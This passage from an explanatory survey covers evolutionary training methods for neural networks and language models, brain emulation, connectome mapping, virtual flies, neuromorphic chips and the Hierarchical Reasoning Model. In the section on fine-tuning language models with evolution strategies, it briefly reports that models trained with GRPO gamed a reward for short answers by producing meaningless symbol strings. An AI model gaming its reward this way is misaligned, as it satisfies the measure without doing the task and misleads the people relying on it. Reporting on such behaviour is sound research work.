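In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, of the University of Texas at Austin, published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). NEAT starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. A mutation can change a weight, add a connection or insert a neuron into an existing connection. An inserted neuron's incoming connection gets a weight of 1 and its outgoing connection keeps the old weight, so the network at first behaves much as it did before.

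Combining two networks with different structures usually produces offspring that work poorly. NEAT therefore gives every new connection a serial number and matches connections by number when it combines networks. A new neuron also tends to lower a network's score until later mutations have tuned its weights. To allow time for this tuning, NEAT groups similar networks into species, and each network competes mainly within its own species.

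In the hardest of Stanley and Miikkulainen's tests, a network had to balance two poles on a moving cart without any information about speed. NEAT solved it after testing 33,184 networks on average, compared with 169,466 for the best earlier method. But these networks were very small. NEAT tested an average of 4,755 networks even to find one that outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, a task that de Garis had also used and that needs only one extra neuron.

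### How evolution strategies estimate a slope

Evolution strategies are a family of evolutionary algorithms that Ingo Rechenberg and others developed in Germany from the 1960s. In the modern version, which Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied to deep networks at OpenAI, the program keeps one parent network. It makes *n* copies with random changes to all the weights, scores each copy, and moves the parent by the average of the changes, weighted by score:

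*θ*_new = *θ* + *α* × (1/*nσ*) × Σ *Fᵢεᵢ*

Here *θ* is the list of weights, *εᵢ* the random direction of the *i*th change, *σ* the size of the changes, *Fᵢ* the score and *α* the step size. The parent moves towards changes that led to high scores and away from those that led to low scores.

The single neuron from the earlier gradient descent example shows how this works. Its inputs are 2 and 1, both weights are 0.5, and it outputs 1.5 when it should output 3. The score is minus the squared error, and we test four changes of size 0.1.

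| Direction of change | New weights | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.96 |
| (−1, +1) | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.4 | −2.56 |
| (+1, +1) | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | −1.44 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | −3.24 |

Multiplying each direction by its score and adding the results gives (2.4, 1.2). Dividing by *nσ* = 0.4 gives (6, 3). Calculus gave slopes of −6 and −3 for the error, so the two methods agree exactly. The signs are reversed because a higher score means a lower error. The program needed only the scores to find this direction.

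The agreement is exact here because the four changes cover both directions evenly. Random changes would give the right answer only on average, and the average takes longer to converge with more weights.

### A thousand samples against a billion weights

Each update has a useful part, along the true slope, and a useless part at right angles to it. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate the typical length of each part for a network with *d* weights and *N* samples. If the score changes linearly with the weights, the useful part has length *α* and the useless part has length *α*√((*d* − 1)/*N*). With *N* fixed at 1,000, the update's direction therefore gets worse as *d* grows.

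| Weights | Sideways movement for each unit forward | Angle from the true slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 5° |
| 1,000 | 1 | 45° |
| 1 million | 32 | 88.2° |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 89.94° |

At 90° the update would make no progress. For a network with a billion weights, the program would have to test about a billion copies at every step to bring the angle back to 45°.

Backpropagation finds all billion slopes in one backward pass. According to Salimans and colleagues, leaving that pass out saves about two thirds of the computation, so a test with backpropagation takes about as much computation as three tests without it. A thousand samples would therefore take more than 300 times as much computation as one test with backpropagation, and give a far worse direction. Predicting the next word produces a smooth error, which suits backpropagation well, so evolution had little chance of becoming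 the main way to train language models.

### OpenAI and Uber in 2017

Evolution has a better chance against gradient descent in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions. Backpropagation can't compute the slope of a game's score, so gradient methods also have to estimate it, by trying random actions. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in a simple estimate of this kind grows with the number of actions in an episode, unlike the noise in an evolution strategy's estimate.

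They tested the method on 51 Atari games, using 720 processors for about an hour per game. It beat the published scores of A3C, a leading gradient method, on 23 games and lost on 28. The differences were often large. The evolved network scored 21 at Pong to A3C's 11.4, but 9.5 at Breakout to A3C's 551.6. Evolution needed three to ten times more play than A3C, although each frame took less computation.

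In the best-known result, evolution trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores. A single 18-core machine took 11 hours, about as long as gradient methods. The work divides easily among computers because they can generate the same random changes from shared seeds and need to exchange only the scores. Using more machines saved time but did not reduce the total computation, which was 240 core-hours on 1,440 cores and 198 on 18.

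In December 2017 Uber AI Labs published five papers on neuroevolution. In the best known, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues used an even simpler genetic algorithm that did not estimate a slope. It copied one of the 20 best networks, added random noise to its weights, and repeated this to fill a population of 1,000. Each network had more than four million weights. On 13 Atari games, A3C had the best score on four, while the genetic algorithm, OpenAI's evolution strategy and DQN, an older gradient method, each had the best score on three. The genetic algorithm took about an hour to train on 720 cores or four hours on one desktop computer. On one game, Frostbite, choosing weights at random beat A3C, DQN and the evolution strategy. A game that random guessing can solve is a weak test of learning, so such results reflect the choice of games as much as the merits of evolution.

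In another Uber paper, Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley compared evolution strategies with gradient descent on recognising handwritten digits, a task where the true gradient is available. With a large enough population, evolution came close to gradient descent. Dailey and colleagues recount that the populations in this work ranged from thousands to hundreds of thousands, for a network of about three million weights. Few researchers saw a reason to try the method on language models a thousand times larger.

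### Evolving the learning algorithm and the tasks

Some researchers used evolution to find better ways of learning. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published AutoML-Zero in 2020. It evolved short programs, each with three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers. The search began with empty programs and randomly added, removed or altered basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector. It scored each program by how well it learned to distinguish pairs of image categories.

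Even for simple problems, as few as one program in 10¹² was good. The search nevertheless found linear models and then small neural networks that learned by gradient descent, although nobody had supplied gradients as a building block. The best program was 84.1% accurate, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by people. This is good evidence that evolution can discover a learning algorithm, but the images were tiny and the algorithm was largely the one people already used. In more recent projects, language models propose the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this for the code of optimisation programs.

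POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Clune and Stanley published in 2019, evolved the tasks as well. Its tasks were obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and an evolution strategy trained a separate network for each course. POET periodically altered the courses with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground, and kept the new versions that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tested whether a network trained on one course could outperform another course's own network.

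These transfers were important. One walker had learned to move on flat ground with a knee on the floor. A copy transferred to a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when POET moved it back to the flat course, it beat the original. POET also produced walkers that could complete difficult courses on which direct training with an evolution strategy had failed. But people had chosen the walker's body, the types of obstacle and the reward for moving forward. A run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. It produced better walkers, but nothing suggested that they were developing more general abilities.

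### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

In the same year, Clune (2019) combined these lines of research into a proposal for general AI, *AI-GAs*. He contrasts it with the "manual AI approach", in which researchers discover the pieces of intelligence one by one and somebody eventually has to put them together. An AI-generating algorithm would do this work automatically. It would need to learn the structure of networks, as NEAT did on a small scale, learn the learning algorithms, as AutoML-Zero later tried to, and generate suitable environments, as POET did. The three parts could use gradient descent as well as evolution.

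Clune argues that either approach could reach general AI first and that both deserve research. He also appeals to natural evolution, so the selection effect that weakens Shulman and Bostrom's arguments weakens his too.

An obvious objection to AI-generating algorithms is the amount of computation they need. Such an algorithm has to train a learner before it can score the method that produced the learner, so each score may take as much computation as a whole training run. The total depends on how many shortcuts engineers can find, as it would in a rerun of natural evolution.

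A second difficulty is deciding which environments to keep. POET could use distance walked, but a search for general intelligence needs a way to measure whether networks learn anything worthwhile from a new environment, because a random generator can produce endless variety that teaches them nothing. De Garis lacked a fitness function for networks, and the same problem applies to their environments.

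Developments since 2019 also weaken Clune's reason for thinking the manual approach would be slow. Language models became far more general without researchers first having to assemble many separate pieces. Researchers designed one fairly simple architecture and trained it on a huge amount of human writing, which served much of the purpose Clune had intended for generated environments. Clune could still answer that this supports his wider view that learned solutions replace hand-designed ones.

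If an AI-generating algorithm did reach human level, it would probably be what Chalmers calls an extendible method. How fast it then improved would depend on how long each new generation took to train and test, which Clune's proposal does not settle.

### Thirty variants of a language model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They pretrain it by gradient descent to predict text, then fine-tune it for particular kinds of task, often with reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies instead of gradient descent for the second stage. They changed all the weights of existing models, which had up to eight billion weights each, with a population of only 30. Miikkulainen, who had helped invent NEAT, was a co-author.

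Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution with PPO and GRPO, two standard gradient methods for reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and makes the better answers more likely.

| Model | Before training | Best gradient result | Evolution strategy |
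|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All the methods used the same number of training examples. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found a smaller advantage in an independent comparison, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a newer model with four billion weights on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 rounds, evolution was ahead of GRPO on every task, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. It is safer to conclude that evolution can match gradient methods at this stage than that it is generally much better.

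Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalised them for straying too far from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not, even without a penalty. The researchers suggest that evolution favours weights that still score well after small random changes, and that weights that game the reward are less likely to do so. This is plausible, but a test with one simple reward does not show that evolution resists such gaming in general.

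The method also helps when a reward is hard to optimize with gradient descent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for instance, uses it to train models to judge their own knowledge, because the reward depends on how a model's answer relates to its separate statement about whether it knows the answer.

### Why so few can be enough

For a model with seven billion weights and a population of 30, the formula correctly gives about 15,000 units of sideways movement for every unit of progress, but it was a mistake to assume that this much sideways movement must do harm.

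Salimans and colleagues had already noticed that the number of weights can overstate the difficulty of a problem. Duplicating every input to a simple model doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder. Pretrained language models have similar redundancy. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned one by adjusting just 200 numbers, which a fixed random rule translated into changes to all its weights. On one task, this achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a small set of directions of change in the weights accounts for most of the improvement, and that this is why small populations work.

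Hoy and colleagues measured how the weights move in the other directions. If no change affected the score, evolution would wander at random, and after *T* rounds the weights would have moved a distance of about *α*√(*dT*/*N*). With their step size of 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 rounds and 30 variants, the formula gives 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving only 1.0. Almost all of evolution's movement was therefore irrelevant to the task. The researchers also mixed the weights of the two trained models in various proportions, and the mixtures performed about as well as the originals, so performance was nearly constant across the long distance evolution had moved.

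Dailey and colleagues explain how the population size matters. Leaving out noise in the scores and some smaller effects, the expected gain from one round is

gain ≈ *αG* − *α*²*C*/(2*N*)

where *G* is the steepness of the slope and *C* is the total downward curvature in all directions. The first term is the benefit of moving forward, which does not depend on the number of variants. The second is the damage from moving sideways, which averaging reduces. Suppose the benefit is 1 and the damage with a single variant would be 6. The round would then lower the score by 5. With six variants it would break even, with 30 it would gain 0.8, and with 300 it would gain 0.98. Once the damage is small, a larger population achieves little more, and in their experiments the gain levelled off at about 30. *C* stays manageable, even with billions of weights, because most directions are nearly flat.

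This also explains the "paradox" in their title. When they trained a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 variants were often worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. Random changes to so many weights have almost exactly the same length, so they all do roughly the same damage. The program subtracts the average score to remove the effect of that shared damage, and the remaining differences show which directions are better. With smaller changes, some variants did beat the parent, but training went worse because noise in the scores hid the differences. Following only the best variant also worked less well than averaging all 30.

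The program uses the offspring only to estimate which way to move the parent, then discards them all. Selection in nature and in de Garis's machine works differently, because improvement there depends on the survival of offspring that are better than their rivals.

Thirty is not a fixed minimum either. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved several capable models with a population of two. Training with so few variants had failed partly because of the usual rescaling of scores. With two variants, rescaling turns any difference into +1 and −1, even if the better variant answered only one more question correctly. Training worked when Cho and Han switched the rescaling off.

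### Does pretraining leave good models nearby?

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced repeated rounds with a single one. They created up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a pretrained model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. Across models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the proportion of random changes that improved a task increased with size. Most of the improved models became worse at other tasks. Gan and Isola think pretraining surrounds a large model with so many good variants that almost any search will find some.

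Varied answers, selection and voting may account for much of the improvement. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights alone and added random biases to the model's output scores for each possible next word. On most reasoning tasks, this did at least as well as changing all the weights. Gan and Isola themselves attribute some of the improvement to better formatting of answers. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 300 random changes to each of 18 models and kept the best 20 variants of each. For 12 of the models, at least some of those variants still did better on new mathematics questions, but on average only a fifth of the selected variants did.

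Sideways movement that leaves a model's score on Countdown unchanged can still weaken abilities that the task does not test. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on their four tasks in succession, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with evolution and fell 1.3 with GRPO. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also found significant losses of earlier abilities after training with evolution.

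### Evolution from scratch

None of these fine-tuning results shows that evolution could have trained the language models from scratch. Evolution with small populations does not always require pretraining. Dailey and colleagues trained an image network from random weights with 16 variants per round, but that network had only 60,000 weights and learned to recognise digits.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the most direct attempt at pretraining a language model with evolution. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each random change to a table of weights from two much smaller tables. A 4,000 by 4,000 table may then need only 8,000 random numbers instead of 16 million, which makes huge populations practical. They trained a small model to predict text one character at a time, with populations of up to 1,048,576. A population of two did far worse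 than the largest, which reached an error of 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation. But evolution used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation.

Even this comparison somewhat favors evolution, because the two networks had different designs and the second used a basic form of gradient descent. The experiment does show that evolution can train a language model from scratch, even one that uses only whole numbers and would be awkward to train by backpropagation. Evolution could be useful if computing power became plentiful and text scarce. At present, a company that used it for pretraining would pay far more for a result that gradient descent can provide.

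Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies "may be a necessary ingredient for superintelligence" because they can learn from final results without human guidance on each step. This is a weak reason to think evolution is necessary, since GRPO, which uses gradient descent, can do the same. Evolution is easier than gradient descent to spread across many data centres, which could shorten the time between one model and the next. Developers would still need extra machines and a fitness function to measure abilities that no person has.

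## Brain simulations, neuromorphic chips and brain-inspired models, 2005–2026

Engineers who start from the brain do not need a fitness function for general intelligence, because they have a working example to measure and copy. Since 2005 they have simulated brain tissue, built neuromorphic chips and designed AI models based on individual brain mechanisms.

### Markram's ten-year promise

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL in Lausanne, launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate brain tissue in detail. By 2009, the project had simulated elements of a rat's brain, according to New Atlas' *Scientist predicts functional artificial brain in 10 years*. That July, Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said. Ten years later, Ed Yong wrote in an Atlantic article, reprinted by Orbiter (2019), that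 Markram had not succeeded.

In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain, which won a major supercomputing prize. The program had about a billion neurons, but they were very simple, and nobody had measured a real cat's wiring for it to copy. Markram attacked the claim in an open letter to IBM. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* calls the dispute the "catfight". Markram had a good point, because simulating a large number of neurons is not enough to make a program behave like a brain.

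In 2013 the European Commission launched the Human Brain Project under Markram. According to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, the project aimed to simulate an entire human brain by 2023. Its backers promised €1 billion, but Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts the final total at €607 million. In July 2014 more than 250 neuroscientists threatened a boycott. Peter Dayan of University College London called the plan for a larger simulation "radically premature" in a Guardian article quoted by Mind Matters (2020).

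The project then turned mainly to curating data and building tools and simulators for other researchers, according to the Atlantic article quoted in downes.ca's *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*. It ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. An expert panel still gave it a strongly positive assessment, partly for its shared research platform, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. The project may well have been useful to neuroscience, but it fell far short of its original goal. A 2015 model from Markram's group simulated about 30,000 neurons of a rat's cortex, and a human brain has nearly three million times as many.

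Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist quoted in Futurism's *Oversold Science*, said she could do her work with models of hundreds of thousands of neurons and did not see what 70 billion would add. That is a reason for neuroscientists to prefer smaller models, but anyone who wants to copy a particular person's mind cannot use a smaller one.

Markram's failure is a good reason to distrust confident dates from people who run such projects. It is weaker evidence against brain emulation itself, because nobody had a complete wiring diagram of any brain larger than a worm's during those ten years.

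### How much detail an emulation needs

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the requirements for emulating a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Zanichelli and colleagues adopt their distinction between a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, and an emulation, which must produce them by the same internal processes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

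Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain, from a diagram of its functional modules down to the quantum behaviour of its molecules. Most participants at their workshop expected an emulation to need one of three levels in the middle.

| Level | What the model includes | Computing power for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Every neuron, its connections and its pulses | 10¹⁸ FLOPS |
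| Electrophysiology | The electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 10²² FLOPS |
| Metabolome | The concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ FLOPS |

The highest figure is ten million times the lowest, a gap that would take about 46 years to close if computing power doubled every two years. Researchers still do not know which level is right. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation needs glial cells, which surround and support neurons, or the many chemicals that adjust the behaviour of whole circuits.

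Hardware is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain with simple model neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse's brain takes about 10¹⁴ FLOPS, which one recent graphics processor (GPU) can supply. It also takes one to two terabytes of memory, three to seven times what that GPU has. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives about 10¹⁷ FLOPS for a human brain and the memory of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 such GPUs. Large AI companies already have more than that, although moving signals between so many GPUs would slow the simulation down. Researchers have run simplified simulations of nearly human size as feasibility tests. Without a human brain's wiring to copy, however, these simulations do not reproduce human intelligence, just as Modha's did not reproduce a cat's.

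### From a worm to a fly

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, which records which neurons connect and through how many synapses. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years of corrections, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

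| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 1986 | About 300 | About 6,200 |
| Half of a female fruit fly's brain | 2020 | 25,000 | 21 million |
| Whole brain of a female fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | More than 50 million |
| Cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex | 2025 | About 120,000 | 523 million |
| Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | 2026 | More than 166,000 | 125 million |

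According to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), the 2026 map is the largest so far by number of neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses through the brain to the muscles.

The mouse sample is only about 0.2% of the animal's brain. It contains fewer neurons than a fly's whole brain but ten times as many synapses, with an average of about 4,400 per neuron compared with the fly's 360. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare a cell's connections with its activity. People have checked only a small fraction of the tracing. The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain.

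A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 620,000 times as many as the female fly's, and roughly 100 trillion synapses, about two million times as many. Researchers would have to double the number of neurons in their maps about 19 times to go from the fly to a human.

Researchers took 38 years to get from mapping the worm's brain to mapping the whole fly brain, doubling the number of neurons mapped every 4.3 years. At that pace, they would finish a human connectome in about 2106. But they took only four years to get from half a fly's brain to a whole one, and that pace would give a date of about 2055. The forecast deserves little confidence because it shifts by about 50 years depending on the starting point.

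The cost of mapping neurons is also falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at $16,500 per neuron for the worm and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the Human Brain Project's whole budget would have paid for mapping about six million neurons, less than a tenth of a mouse's brain, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A summary of the same research, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain. That may be optimistic for mammals, whose neurons are larger and have more complicated branches for people to check. The images of one human brain would also take up at least two billion terabytes before compression.

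In *Beyond scaling*, Wack (2026) argues that the brains of rodents, primates, humans and whales differ in how they organise feedback, as well as in size. If that is right, enlarging a model of a fly's brain would not produce human abilities, and a team trying to copy those abilities would need data from human brains.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome records the number of synapses between two neurons but not their strength, how long a signal takes to cross them or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Mineault describes the simplest workaround, which Philip Shiu and colleagues used for the fly in 2024. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain, and made the result negative if the connection was inhibitory.

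Suppose neuron A excites neuron C through 12 synapses and neuron B inhibits it through five. The model gives the connections strengths of +12 and −5 times the constant, so A outweighs B. In a living fly, B's synapses might each be three times as strong as A's, which would reverse the result without changing the wiring diagram.

This crude model worked surprisingly well. It predicted which neurons would respond to certain tastes and touches, and it identified circuits for feeding and grooming. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's visual system differently. They kept the measured wiring and used gradient descent to adjust the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion. The activity of its neurons then matched recordings from living flies in dozens of experiments.

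Mineault cautions that these strong results for flies may not extend to larger brains. One fly's brain is wired much like another's, and that wiring produces much of the fly's behaviour. In the mammalian cortex, far more depends on learning. A human emulation would have to include what a person has learned and the ability to keep learning, an ability Shiu's model lacks.

Recordings of brain activity could supply some of the missing values. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even a worm's. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, and many are too slow to catch individual pulses. Researchers mapped the worm's wiring forty years ago, but the best models of the worm still reproduce only particular behaviours.

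### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds the program repeated these steps:

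1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activated the matching sensory neurons.
2. Shiu's model computed how about 140,000 neurons responded.
3. The program read a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and translated their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies moved the body, which changed what the fly sensed.

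A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon did not simulate the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord that turn their signals into leg movements. The team set by hand how strongly each brain signal would affect the body. It also acknowledged that the activity of the visual neurons was somewhat "decorative", because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that much the same video could have come from a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues that viewers cannot judge the brain model from the fly's movements, because a body with walking built in can turn even a badly timed signal into a normal step.

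In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington connected a worm's neural wiring to the virtual body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Realistic behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a faithful brain model whenever a trained network connects the brain to the body.

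A better test is whether the neurons inside the model behave like real ones. *Scientists Use a Brain Map to Predict a Virtual Fruit Fly's Movement* (Xu, 2026), a report from the Chinese press, describes such a test, which researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented in November 2026. They connected each of the virtual fly's 96 leg muscles to its own motor neurons, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. When they prompted the model to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons became active in a pattern similar to the one in living flies. Activating those neurons also made the virtual fly turn. This is much better evidence than Eon's video, though it covers only walking.

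Eon plans to emulate a mouse's 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. It is very unlikely to succeed, because researchers have mapped only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain at the necessary resolution, and current projects aim for 2–3%. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, perhaps within a decade and for a few hundred million dollars.

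Even after that success, a human brain would still be about 86,000 times larger than the biggest brain copied. Emulation therefore looks like a slow route to human-level intelligence, even if emulated researchers could then work very fast, as Hanson and Shulman expected.

### How neuromorphic chips save energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Neuromorphic engineers try to get closer to that figure by imitating two features of the brain.

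One feature that neuromorphic chips copy from the brain is that neurons send pulses only when they have something to signal. In a network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an ordinary chip multiplies every input by every weight, which takes a million multiplications. If only 20 of the inputs send a pulse, a pulse-based chip needs just 20,000 additions and no multiplications, because a pulse is either present or absent. The saving shrinks if the network needs many rounds of pulses to reach an answer, since ten such rounds would take 200,000 additions. If most inputs were active, the chip would save very little.

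The other feature is that the brain stores memories in the same synapses that process signals. In an ordinary computer, fetching a number from main memory can take over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. Some chips avoid this by computing inside the memory. They store each weight as the conductance of a tiny component (how easily current flows through it) and apply each input as a voltage. The current through each component equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents add up where wires meet, so the total current gives an artificial neuron's weighted sum without moving any weights. For example, inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts across conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens give 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamps. The drawback is that small differences between components make the result noisy.

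Two of the largest neuromorphic systems are Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, and Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, from 2025, with more than two billion neurons and 100 billion synapses. Darwin Monkey has about 2% as many neurons as a human brain and 0.1% as many synapses. It uses about 2,000 watts, or roughly 4,000 times as much power per neuron as a human brain.

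### Fast chips for narrow tasks

A team from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built a chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array. It can reconstruct the folded surface of a brain in under half a second, which Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports was between 50 and 478 times as fast as systems using an Nvidia A100. The A100 dates from 2020, so a current processor would be a harder test.

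Another chip imitates the cerebellum, the part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, by ignoring routine signals and responding only to unexpected ones. In simulated tests on heartbeat recordings, it detected irregular beats with 98% accuracy within a fifth of a heartbeat. According to Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control*, it was twice as fast as conventional AI and needed 10,000 times fewer calculations.

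This chip is well suited to heartbeats because almost all of them are alike and it can ignore them. A program that reads a contract or proves a theorem has to process new information constantly. These results are promising for medical devices, but they are not evidence that the chips are close to general intelligence.

A faster chip produces a program's answers sooner but doesn't improve them. A language model run on neuromorphic hardware for a hundredth of the energy would make the same mistakes. Cheaper computation can help indirectly by letting developers train larger models and run more experiments. If developers already had a program with human-level ability, cheaper chips could also speed up a takeoff, because they could run more copies of it.

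### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Other researchers build models that borrow the brain's organisation but run on ordinary processors. The one that attracted the most attention was HRM, from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*). Higher areas of the cortex work over longer timescales than lower ones, and HRM imitates this with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details.

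The fast module updates several times while the slow module stays fixed. The slow module then uses the result to update its plan once, and the fast module starts again from the new plan. An outer loop feeds the whole state back into the model for another pass until a trained signal stops it. With two fast steps for each slow step, two slow steps per pass and 16 passes, the fast module updates 64 times and the slow one 32 times. This lets a small network carry out a long calculation without the written reasoning that language models use.

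HRM has only 27 million weights. Wang and colleagues tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. After training on about 1,000 examples, HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. It also solved very hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes on which those language models scored zero.

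These scores were remarkable for such a small model, but the comparison overstated its advantage. An early version of OpenAI's larger o3 model had scored about 76% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, at a much higher cost. The language models could also write, program and answer questions, whereas Wang and colleagues trained HRM separately for each kind of puzzle.

To support the comparison with the brain, Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions each module's activity varied in. Activity that varies equally in ten directions scores 10. After training on Sudoku, the slow module scored about 90 and the fast one about 30, a ratio of 2.98. The corresponding ratio between high and low areas of a mouse's cortex is about 2.25. Wang and colleagues call this a close match, although HRM's ratio is about a third higher. The modules scored about the same before training,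 so the difference came from learning. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that the difference causes HRM's success.

### Where the score came from

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirms that the model was good for its size, scoring 32% on ARC-AGI-1, but it scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also removed or replaced the model's parts one at a time, and the results were less favourable to the brain analogy.

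| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow one refinement of the answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles | Score falls from 41% to 31% |
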